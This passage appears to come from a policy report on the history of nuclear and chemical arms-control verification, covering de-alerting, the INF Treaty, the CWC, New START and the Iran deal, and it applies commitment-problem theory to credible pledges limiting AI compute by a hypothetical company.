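| Removing batteries or guidance units | Refitting the part | The missing part, during an inspection |
| Storing warheads elsewhere | Weeks | The work, by satellite, and the bare missile, during an inspection |
| Disabling truck launchers | At least a few hours | The launcher, during an inspection |
| Keeping submarines on modified alert | About 18 hours | Nothing while they are at sea |
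| Keeping submarines out of range | The sailing time | Only which submarines are in port |

The time needed to restore a whole force depends on the number of crews. If 50 crews could each restore four silos a day, they would need two and a half days to restore 500 pinned missiles, but the first missile would be ready as soon as a crew had reached it.

Storing the warheads elsewhere is the slowest method to reverse, and its reversal is the easiest to observe, so the American government preferred it. President Bill Clinton told Congress, in a letter reprinted as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Clinton Report on US-Russia Helsinki Joint Statement* (1998), that removing warheads would disable both sides' missiles equally, and that reversing it would take longer and be easier to observe than reversing most other methods. Satellites and START inspections could monitor it. Russia wanted to propose other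 methods. Its experts said it lacked adequate storage for so many warheads, which explains their interest in lids, batteries and flat covers.

### The 1991 initiatives

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. He ordered all strategic bombers and the land-based missiles that the United States was due to give up under START I to stand down from alert immediately (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). For the missiles, this meant not waiting for the treaty's seven-year schedule. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same with its missiles and to confine its mobile missiles to their garrisons.

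The next day, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to relax the alert they had kept for more than 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Bush also ended the alert for the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines. These steps took only a few days, and air force personnel then soon unloaded the bombers' weapons and put them in storage.

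Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, replied within about a week. He ordered more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated, promised to keep his bombers at low readiness, and confined his rail-mobile missiles to their garrisons. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended* reports that Soviet commanders had already put mobile missiles back in their garages during the August coup, to reassure the world that the turmoil did not threaten peace. Foreigners could see this, but it was weaker evidence of reduced readiness than it seemed, because the garage roofs slide open so that a truck can fire its missile from inside. In 1997 Russia still had some garaged missiles ready to launch on warning.

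Bush went furthest with tactical weapons, the shorter-range ones meant for armies and navies. He ordered the military to eliminate all American ground-launched tactical weapons, including nuclear artillery shells, and to remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He chose not to negotiate, arguing that talks would only prolong the life of these weapons. In the following months both countries moved many thousands of tactical warheads into central storage, and about 2,500 went from Ukraine to Russia in 1991 and 1992.

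Nobody verified the tactical pledges. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994), an American official acknowledged that neither these withdrawals nor the bomber stand-down had a verification regime like START's. One reason was speed, since negotiating an inspection system takes time. The weapons were also much harder to count than long-range missiles in silos. A gun that fires nuclear shells can also fire ordinary ones, and a ship that has unloaded its nuclear cruise missiles may look exactly like one that still carries them.

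The wording also allowed the United States to redeploy the weapons. Bush said that ships would not carry tactical weapons "under normal circumstances", and that the warheads he did not destroy would be available in a future crisis. The initiatives moved a great many weapons quickly, but in 1998 Clinton's letter still listed Washington's limited information about the Russian stockpile as a concern, along with the large difference between the two countries' tactical arsenals.

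### The 1994 detargeting pledge

On 14 January 1994, Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. The *Moscow Declaration* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994) set a deadline of 30 May 1994 but included no method for either side to check that the other had complied.

American officials explained the mechanics to reporters the same day. Newer American missiles, such as the Peacekeeper, could be left without a target. The older Minuteman III needed a target in its guidance computer, so the air force would aim it at the open ocean. An official told a reporter there would be no verification and, when asked whether the Russians had objected to it, replied that "the issue didn't really come up".

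Checking the pledge would have been very hard. An inspector would have had to read the target data in a missile's computer, which neither side would want to show, and a crew could have changed the data as soon as the inspector left. The official said this would take minutes, while Blair and colleagues say that commanders could reload target coordinates within seconds. Either way, removing a missile's target barely reduced its readiness.

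The two accounts also disagree about safety. The officials claimed that detargeting strengthened protection against accidental or unauthorised launches. Blair and colleagues deny this for Russian missiles. They say that a Russian missile launched without a new target being programmed would automatically return to its primary wartime target. If Blair and colleagues are right, the pledge did not protect Americans from an accidental Russian launch, which was the danger it seemed best suited to reduce.

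The pledge set an exact date, 30 May 1994, but after it neither country could tell whether the other had kept its word. Observers quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* called the pledge "purely symbolic, totally unverifiable", and they were right about its effect on readiness. It did have some value as a political gesture. The two militaries had discussed in detail how they would detarget their missiles, which the officials found astonishing so soon after the Cold War.

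### Missiles due for elimination

De-alerting went furthest with weapons that governments had already agreed to scrap. Scrapping a missile and its silo takes years, but crews can take the missile out of service much sooner. By December 1996 the United States had removed the warheads and missiles from every launcher it had to eliminate under START I, years ahead of schedule, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*.

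Treaty data published by the Arms Control Association show the result for the Minuteman II, whose deployed warheads fell from 450 in September 1990 to one in July 1998. But over the same period, the count for the Minuteman III rose from 1,500 to 1,950, so the total for American land-based missiles went from 2,450 to 2,451. These totals follow the treaty's counting rules and do not show how many warheads were on alert. Still, they show that judging a whole force by the part its owner stands down can mislead.

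Ukraine took the more drastic step of giving up its warheads. It had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up, most of them on missiles aimed at the United States. Under an agreement signed on the day of the detargeting pledge, the warheads were to be removed from all 46 of its SS-24 missiles, which carried ten each, within ten months. Russia would dismantle the warheads and compensate Ukraine with fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the United States would advance $60 million to start the process. A White House fact sheet in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994) reports that no warheads remained in Ukraine on 1 June 1996. Once the warheads were in Russia, Ukraine could not return its missiles to service by itself.

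A later attempt, tied to the START II treaty, failed. The treaty, signed in 1993, would have eliminated many more missiles, including all land-based ones with several warheads. In Helsinki in March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to extend the deadline for this by five years, to the end of 2007. In return, each side would deactivate these missiles by 31 December 2003, either removing their warheads or taking "other jointly agreed steps". An Arms Control Association analysis noted that this would put the missiles out of operation four years before they had to be eliminated, though not irreversibly.

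The two governments put the 2003 deadline into formal letters, but tied it to other events. Federation of American Scientists' *START II Protocol and Letters on Early Deactivation* (1997) records that the letters would take effect only when START II did, and that the two sides' experts would begin working out the methods of deactivation only then. Russia added that it expected a further treaty, START III, to be in force well before the deadline. According to NTI's *START II*, Russia declared START II null and void in June 2002, eighteen months before the deadline. The duty to deactivate never became binding, so neither side broke it.

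### A plan in hours, days and weeks

The 1991 steps had mostly affected bombers and ageing missiles. Blair and colleagues wanted to extend them to the forces each side expected to keep. Under their plan, the United States would act first, without a treaty, because it had the stronger forces and the more reliable command system. They expected Russia to follow, and thought the two countries could carry out most of the plan within a year or two.

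The plan sorts weapons by how long they would take to return to alert. This table groups the main steps that way.

| Time to return to alert | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| At least a few hours | None (it has no mobile missiles) | All truck-mounted missiles |
| At least 24 hours | All missile submarines at sea | All missile submarines, in port and at sea |
| Set by crews and equipment | About 500 Minuteman III missiles, pinned at first | Other silo missiles due for elimination under START II |
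| Weeks, judging by the estimate for silo missiles | Warheads of the 50 MX missiles and of eight submarines | Warheads of 46 SS-24 missiles and of 15 submarines |

If Russia reciprocated, the United States would replace the pins with a measure that took much longer to reverse. Both countries might keep a few hundred warheads each on high alert until Britain, France and China joined. Eventually, all nuclear states would store most of their warheads apart from their missiles, then destroy most of the warheads and most of the missiles.

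Later versions vary the order. Blair's chapter in *Reykjavik Revisited* (2008) includes procedural options, such as dropping prompt launches and massive attacks from the war plans. That would give leaders more time to decide, but outsiders could hardly check it, since a state can secretly keep a second plan. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020) considers how the United States could meet its security goals with all its land-based missiles off alert.

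### Would a crisis start a race to re-alert?

Defenders of alert forces worry that if relations broke down, one side might begin returning its missiles to alert as a precaution. The other might mistake this for preparation for an attack and hurry to do the same. Whichever side finished first could be tempted to strike while the other was still unready.

A simple model shows what determines the size of this temptation. Suppose that each side has stood down 400 missiles and can restore them at a steady rate over T days. One side starts in secret, and the other notices after d days and starts at once. If d is no longer than T, the first side's lead in ready missiles is:

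lead = 400 × d / T

If one side can restore its force in two days and the other takes a day to notice, the first side has 200 missiles ready before the other has any. If restoring the force takes 20 days, that lead is only 20 missiles. Slower methods therefore make racing to restore alert less attractive, provided the other side notices just as quickly. Removing warheads is better than pinning switches by this measure, because it takes longer to reverse and the work is visible by satellite.

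But even a small lead could matter, because stored warheads sit together in a limited number of depots. *Reykjavik Revisited* warns that a few weapons restored in secret could threaten to destroy a stockpile concentrated like this. An attacker has to use a warhead on each missile in its own silo, but moving hundreds of warheads into a few depots leaves fewer targets to hit.

Blair and colleagues answer that each side would keep some weapons that the other could not find. Under their plan, six American submarines with up to 576 warheads would remain hidden at sea. They would need a day to prepare a launch, but they could do this after an attack. Destroying the about 500 pinned Minuteman III missiles would still take a massive strike on their silos.

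This is convincing for the United States but less so for Russia, which would have two hidden submarines with 128 to 400 warheads and nine to 18 truck-mounted missiles in the field. Its other 2,700 or so land-based warheads would be in about 340 silos. A Russian planner could reasonably doubt that two submarines were enough, since a single American vessel that Russia had lost track of might sink one of them. Russia would have needed more submarines on patrol to feel as safe as the United States, and it lacked the money and trained crews for that.

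Alert forces also complicate an attacker's plans. If missiles that survive a first strike take a day to prepare, a second strike might destroy them before they can fire. This objection to taking weapons off alert applies to missiles in silos and garages, whose locations the attacker already knows, but much less to missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find.

The two sides of this argument weigh different dangers. Blair and colleagues considered a deliberate surprise attack remote, and a mistaken or unauthorised launch much more pressing, because Russia's radars were decaying and its crews faced poor conditions. A race lasting days to put weapons back on alert would be dangerous, but it would leave leaders time to talk, which a 15-minute decision does not. Their judgement rested partly on the milder politics of 1997. Someone who thinks a surprise attack is more likely today will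 put more weight on keeping forces on alert. But hostility also makes false alarms more dangerous, because leaders are more likely to believe them.

### Can inspection give away the targets?

Checking a weapon can also help an enemy find it. This hardly matters for silos, because both sides have known their locations for decades. But a navy that reported its submarines' positions to prove they were out of range would give up the secrecy that protects them. Mobile missiles in the field have the same problem, and so might warhead depots whose locations the other side does not yet know.

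Blair and colleagues accept that neither country could determine the status of the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements. They would begin these steps without verification and look for ways to add it later. They suggest electronic seals that would show whether someone had put back a part removed from a missile and could report by encrypted satellite link. On a submarine, a seal might have to report only after the vessel returned to port, because a signal sent from sea could reveal its position. Inspectors would then have to wait until a patrol ended to learn whether the crew had kept its missiles off alert.

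### Where practice stands now

Neither country adopted the whole plan. Ten years after the article, Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that the two sides still aimed thousands of weapons at each other and kept some of their missiles on hair-trigger alert. *We’ve Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too* (Wright, March 2017) put the number of weapons ready to launch within minutes at about 900 on each side. That figure is too old to use as a count for 2026.

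Smaller arsenals, rather than de-alerting, probably explain most of the fall in warheads on alert from more than 5,000 in 1997 to about 1,800 in 2017. Blair and colleagues predicted that if the United States and Russia cut their arsenals to about 2,000 strategic warheads each without changing their alert practices, half of those could still be ready to launch within minutes. That would be about 2,000 warheads in total, close to the 1,800 that Wright reported.

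The United States still maintains a detailed system for judging missile warnings. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, summarises a US military instruction that sets out who is responsible for warning of a nuclear missile attack and how to measure the system's performance. A country would want such a system whether or not it planned to launch on warning, so the instruction does not show how many missiles are on alert. Russian practice is harder to determine, and the 2017 estimate is at best a rough guide to it.

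### What made some steps checkable

The steps that others could check involved objects large enough to count. A silo does not move, a submarine in port shows up in satellite images, and an inspector can see whether a missile has its warheads. START I also gave each side the right to inspect the other's missiles, so the two governments did not have to create a new inspection system for every step.

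Removing a warhead reduces readiness only until someone puts it back, so the checks have to continue. Random inspections are much more likely to catch large violations than small ones. Suppose a state has removed the warheads from 400 silos and inspectors visit 20 of them at random. If the state has secretly rearmed 100 silos, the inspectors have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance falls to about 65 per cent if it has rearmed 20, and to about 10 per cent if it has rearmed two.

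Monitoring the silo doors could help close this gap, because a crew cannot put a warhead back without opening the silo. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000) compared the cost and effectiveness of several ways to do this. It found that other options could be cheaper and more effective than inspections and satellites, for which there was already a precedent, and that random monitoring with door sensors was among the most promising.

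Slow reversal makes all of these checks more useful. If returning a warhead to its missile takes weeks, a satellite that passes over every few days has several chances to see the work. But even a perfect inspection gives little assurance about a missile's status later that day if a crew can restore it in an hour.

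## Have states met arms-control deadlines?

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty of 1987 and met its three-year deadline. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States promised to destroy its chemical weapons by April 2007 but did not finish until July 2023. Both treaties gave inspectors the right to observe the destruction, so it is fairly clear what happened and when. The alert measures of 1991 and 1994 mostly lacked such inspections.

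| Commitment | Date | What it limited | Who checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium | 6 August 1985 to 1 January 1986, then extended | Nuclear explosions | Seismologists, some of them on Soviet soil | Kept until February 1987 |
| INF Treaty | 1 June 1991 | Missiles, launchers and bases | Each other's inspectors, and satellites | Met, but the treaty collapsed in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 April 2007, or 2012 at the latest | Declared chemical weapons | International inspectors | Russia and the United States missed both dates |
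| Moscow Treaty | 31 December 2012 | Strategic warheads | Nobody, under the treaty itself | Another treaty replaced it in 2011 |
| New START | 5 February 2018 | Deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Each other's inspectors, and satellites | Met, but the treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Relief on completion; main limits for 10 to 15 years | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | International Atomic Energy Agency | Iran made the cuts by January 2016, and the deal later failed |

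### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), gave the two countries three years from its entry into force to eliminate them, and 18 months for those with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988.

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites as of 1 November 1987, and had to update it every six months. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how inspectors spent July and August 1988 comparing the lists with what they found at the sites. This gave both governments a baseline before most of the destruction.

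The treaty also set an interim limit. After 29 months, each side's longer-range missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads in total. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and the American missiles one each, so the limit allowed 200 American missiles but only 66 SS-20s. An inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) shows that 200 SS-20s remained at the end of the second year. The Soviet Union therefore had to destroy at least 134 of them in the next five months. It accepted a faster pace because it had started with more than twice as many missiles, and the interim limit was meant to make the two sides equal before the reductions were complete.

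Crews crushed, burned, blew up or cut apart the missiles in front of the other side's inspectors. By the end of the first year they had destroyed 945 Soviet and 324 American missiles, according to an FAS chronology. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records that the shorter-range missiles were destroyed a month early. The last SS-20 was destroyed on 12 May 1991, and the last Soviet launchers on 28 May, four days before the deadline.

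Inspectors also had to make sure that no banned missiles were hidden at former bases. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, so an SS-25 canister might have concealed an SS-20. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern of neutrons from the SS-25's single warhead, so inspectors measured the canister from outside and compared the result with earlier readings. If the readings differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened. The procedure let them check the number of warheads without learning how the warheads worked.

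The INF Treaty required the two superpowers to separate the nuclear warheads from the missiles, but not to dismantle the warheads. It did not bind other countries. West Germany and several Soviet allies owned missiles of the same kinds and chose to scrap them, some as late as 2002, without INF inspections.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia and the United States later accused each other of violations. The main American accusation concerned a Russian cruise missile, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Both countries had met the deadline for destroying their missiles, but the ban lasted only another 28 years.

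### Late chemical weapons and hidden ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. According to the text on acts.co.za, states had to destroy at least 1 per cent of their most dangerous weapons within three years and all of them within ten. SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011) gives the intermediate targets as 20 per cent after five years and 45 per cent after seven. By the ten-year deadline, states had destroyed only about a quarter of all declared stocks.

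The convention allowed extensions of up to five years. The table shows how states fared with them.

| State | Declared stock, in tons | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | About 2,000 | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | About 2,000 | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Russia | About 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| Libya | About 1,400 | April 2012 | January 2018 |
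| United States | About 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

The delays were partly due to the size of the stockpiles. Destroying nerve agent safely takes special plants, and a country with 40,000 tons needs several. Russia also needed foreign money. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a law article, notes that the G8 countries promised up to $20 billion over ten years for weapons projects that included this work. Libya was delayed by a broken heating unit, UN sanctions that kept out spare parts, and a civil war. Albania's incinerator reportedly burned out, and Albania told the treaty organisation two days before its deadline that it would be late.

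The interim steps gave other states an early warning. Russia needed an extension even for its 45 per cent milestone, as the *Proposal by the Russian Federation on Setting a Specific Date* (2006), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), records. In October 2003, three and a half years before the final American deadline, OPCW members agreed in principle to extend it, according to a later OPCW decision. With a single deadline in 2007, states could have put off admitting the problem for much longer.

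By late 2011 it was clear that some states would miss the 2012 deadline too, and the convention allowed no further extension. In OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the members told each late state to submit a detailed plan with its own completion date, report on progress at every regular council session, and invite delegations to visit its destruction plants. Inspectors would continue their independent count. The decision described the delay as "unrelated to the commitment" of the late states.

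Iran objected and wanted the members to call this non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short time limit. Iran had the better legal argument, since the convention says destruction may "in no case" take more than 15 years. The United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its stock by the end of 2011, but the remaining tenth was more than South Korea or India had ever declared.

The gentler approach at least kept the work going under inspection. The United States set itself a new deadline of 30 September 2023 and finished early, according to HDIAC, an American defence information centre. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the last declared weapon was destroyed in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. It is impossible to know whether a formal finding of non-compliance would have produced the same result sooner.

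Unlike a state that is late to destroy weapons it has shown inspectors, a state that cheats hides them. NDTV's *"Important Milestone": Watchdog Says World's Chemical Weapons Irreversibly Destroyed* (2023) notes that the OPCW has blamed Syria for chemical attacks during its civil war. OPCW investigators attributed sarin attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, more than three years after Syria had joined the convention and supposedly declared its whole stock. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after inspectors had verified the end of Russia's declared stockpile. On a chart of tons destroyed by date, Syria and Russia would both have looked better than the United States.

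### From the Moscow Treaty to New START

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002. Each country had to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic nuclear warheads on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired, so either side could have exceeded the limit the day before or after. The treaty set no interim steps, and the two governments never agreed exactly which warheads to count.

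It had no verification of its own either. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspections under the older START I treaty still gave each side some information. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once START I had ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal would cost too much. The arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, whom Baker quotes, wrote that the newer treaty "isn't arms control but domestic political theater".

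That seems about right, although both arsenals did shrink. The United States said it was already within the range in 2009, and it had planned those reductions before it signed the Moscow Treaty. New START replaced that treaty in February 2011, before the one day on which its limit was to apply.

New START gave both countries seven years to meet three limits, and then required them to stay within those limits. The table compares the limits with what each side declared on the deadline, 5 February 2018.

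| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,350 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 652 | 527 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 779 |

The two sides exchanged data twice a year, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile directly instead of assuming a standard number for its type, as they had under START I. Even so, Russia disputed the American total. The United States counted only what it could use at the time, so it left out 41 bombers it had converted and 56 submarine launch tubes it had disabled. Russia said it could not confirm that these changes were irreversible, and it worried about how quickly the United States could bring the bombers and tubes back into use.

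The United States and Russia met New START's deadline and kept to its limits for years, but inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The two countries extended the treaty by five years in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

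### The Soviet test moratorium

In late July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until at least 1 January 1986, and would continue after that if the United States joined it. The Reagan administration declined, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and that nobody could verify a ban well enough.

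Gorbachev extended the halt anyway. In January 1986 he moved the end date to 31 March, and then said the Soviet Union would not test again until the United States did. The United States tested on 10 April, and the Soviet Union declared itself free to resume but did not. In May, less than three weeks after the Chernobyl accident, Gorbachev set a new end date of 6 August. In August he moved it to 1 January 1987.

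In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union on 26 February, almost 19 months after its halt began. The United States had carried out about two dozen tests during the halt.

Other countries could check this promise fairly well without Soviet help, because underground explosions shake the ground far away, but they were less sure of detecting small explosions or telling them from earthquakes. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, scientists from American universities were recording seismic signals at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site. Two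 more stations followed.

The stations confirmed only part of the moratorium, because they started 11 months after it began and stood near only one of the two Soviet test sites. When Soviet testing resumed, the scientists had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

Still, a private group had put foreign instruments near a secret military site, something Soviet governments had resisted for decades. In 1988 each government measured one of the other's explosions at close range, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties that limited the size of such explosions. The moratorium did not lead the United States to stop testing, but it helped show how outsiders could check a later agreement.

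### Iran and a limit measured in time

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated at the time that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. This breakout time did not include the time needed to build a working bomb. The negotiators wanted to extend the breakout time to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years.

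Uranium for a bomb must be rich in one isotope, uranium-235, and centrifuges enrich it by spinning it as a gas. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. A rough formula for breakout time is:

breakout time = separative work still needed / (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

The deal reduced the number of centrifuges enriching uranium from about 10,000 to 5,060 and capped the stock of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms of uranium gas. The cap matters because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade has already been done by the time it is low-enriched. Making 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at weapons grade takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from low-enriched uranium. The table applies the formula to give illustrative results, assuming that each centrifuge does 0.8 units a year.

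| | Large uranium stock | Stock capped at 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 centrifuges | 2 months | 7 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges | 4 months | 13 months |

Neither limit would have been enough alone. The estimate of 13 months also depends on how much uranium a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark, but Baker notes that critics consider this far too high. If a bomb needed half as much, the estimate would fall to about five months.

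Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran got most of its sanctions relief only after the IAEA confirmed that it had cut back its nuclear program. Iran put about 13,000 surplus centrifuges into storage under IAEA monitoring, shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016 the agency reported that Iran had finished, and the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions the same day. Iran had nothing to gain by delaying, and it finished within three months after the deal took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention offered no comparable reward for finishing on time.

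Receiving sanctions relief only on completion left Iran exposed afterwards, however. It had sent its uranium to Russia and filled its reactor core with concrete, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. Donald Trump did so in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He and other critics objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. The deal's defenders replied that a year's warning for a decade was better than two months' warning now.

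Iran waited a year and then exceeded the uranium cap in July 2019. It began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, and in February 2023 an American defence official put its breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, UN sanctions returned that September, and American and Israeli strikes resumed on 28 February 2026. The deal had lengthened Iran's breakout time as intended, but only while both sides wanted to keep it.

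### Do weak inspections lead to strong ones?

Baker's paper was an early attempt to apply this record to AI. It found that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement had no known major failures, while several weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Because each strong system had followed a weaker one, Baker recommended setting up a limited system for AI early, so that states could strengthen it later.

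Verification of Soviet-American missile treaties became more intrusive between 1972 and 1991. The first agreements relied on satellites because the Soviet Union considered inspectors spies and refused to admit them. The INF Treaty then introduced inspections for shorter-range missiles, and START I extended them to the long-range missiles that mattered more. But the next treaty to take effect, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no inspections of its own, and today there are none. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also began without inspectors, and in 2001 major powers blocked a plan to add verification.

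Wan and colleagues' database of 128 arms-control agreements from 1817 to 2021 provides a better test than the history of the strongest systems, which leaves out weak ones that stayed weak. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, despite the precedents they had by then. Wan and colleagues did this work at a two-day event, so their classification of the treaties may be rough, but that would not easily explain a drop from 17 to zero.

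Fear seems to have mattered at least as much as precedent. In the early 1990s governments learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb at secret sites while inspectors were visiting its declared ones. They responded by negotiating much wider powers for the IAEA, which could use them because it already had inspectors, laboratories and agreements with most of the countries concerned. Baker allows for this, and says only that an early AI verification system would let states close its gaps quickly "if and when the political will arises". That is a good reason to build one, but the nuclear record suggests it could stay weak for decades unless something frightens governments into strengthening it.

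## Why would a rival believe the promise?

Anyone who gives up AI computing in exchange for a rival's promise takes the same risk Iran took in its nuclear deal. The rival may be sincere when it signs but find a year later that it has more to gain from breaking the promise than from keeping it.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war costs both sides something, there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why rational leaders may miss it. One side may know more about its own strength or resolve than the other does, and have a reason to bluff. Or both may see a good settlement, but one of them would later have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

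Fearon explains preventive wars as a commitment problem. A rising power could offer concessions to a declining one that is considering an attack, but it cannot bind itself to keep making them once it is the stronger of the two. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay, applies this argument to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

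A pledge to reduce compute raises both of Fearon's difficulties. Northfield's rival may doubt that the company is running at 140 megawatts, and it may also doubt that Northfield will want to stay there in October, when a competitor releases a better model. Reading the power meters settles only the first doubt. Northfield has to settle the second by changing what it would gain or lose by cheating.

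### Ways to bind oneself

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the usual answer to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states become more credible by tying their own hands. The standard example is a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy knows he can't retreat. A party that promises restraint has to give up some of its means of advancing instead.

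*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can make a promise credible. He can tie his hands by creating a penalty he will suffer only if he fails to follow through, such as anger at home, or sink costs by spending money at the outset, for instance to mobilise troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two mechanisms that this leaves out. The table applies all four to Northfield.

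| Type of cost | When Northfield pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Crushing chips that still work |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Leaving chips idle month after month |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it cheats | A fine for exceeding 140 megawatts |
| Reducible | Now, but it can earn the money back | A deposit that a third party returns if Northfield complies |

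Suppose each of Northfield's 43,000 surplus chips is worth $30,000 and could earn $2 an hour. Crushing them would cost about $1.3 billion. Leaving them idle would cost about $2 million a day, or $380 million from the end of June to the end of December.

A sunk cost shows only that Northfield was willing to pay it. The company could burn $1.3 billion in banknotes and be just as able to cheat the next day. Crushing the chips is better because it also lengthens the restoration time. Leaving chips idle also costs money, but Northfield can stop paying whenever it likes by switching them back on. Quek notes that such instalments create their own commitment problem and may need a penalty to back them up.

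Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each type of signal. All four types increased credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. That is a point in favour of refundable deposits, though a rival's intelligence service may not judge signals as the participants did.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they also run a greater risk of war because they have made it harder to back down. A party that has tied its hands on compute could similarly be stuck with its limit after the other side has abandoned its own. Any penalty for exceeding the limit should therefore lapse if the other side cheats first.

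Public promises are the easiest way to bind oneself, and perhaps the least reliable. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that leaders are rarely punished at home simply for going back on a threat, and that authoritarian governments do not see this punishment in the way audience cost theory expects. If promises work like threats, the Chinese government may give little weight to an American company's pledge, however much the company's customers would resent a breach.

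### When does cheating pay?

A party that follows only its own interests will keep its promise when:

chance of detection × loss on detection > gain from cheating

Suppose Northfield could gain $300 million by secretly running its surplus chips. If it expects inspectors to catch it half the time, the loss from being caught must exceed $600 million to deter it.

The longer a breach lasts, the more likely inspectors are to find it. The next table uses an assumed 20 per cent chance of detection in any month of the breach, and counts six weeks as a month and a half.

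| Length of breach | Chance of detection | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 28% | 3.5 |
| Three months | 49% | 2.0 |
| Six months | 74% | 1.4 |
| One year | 93% | 1.1 |
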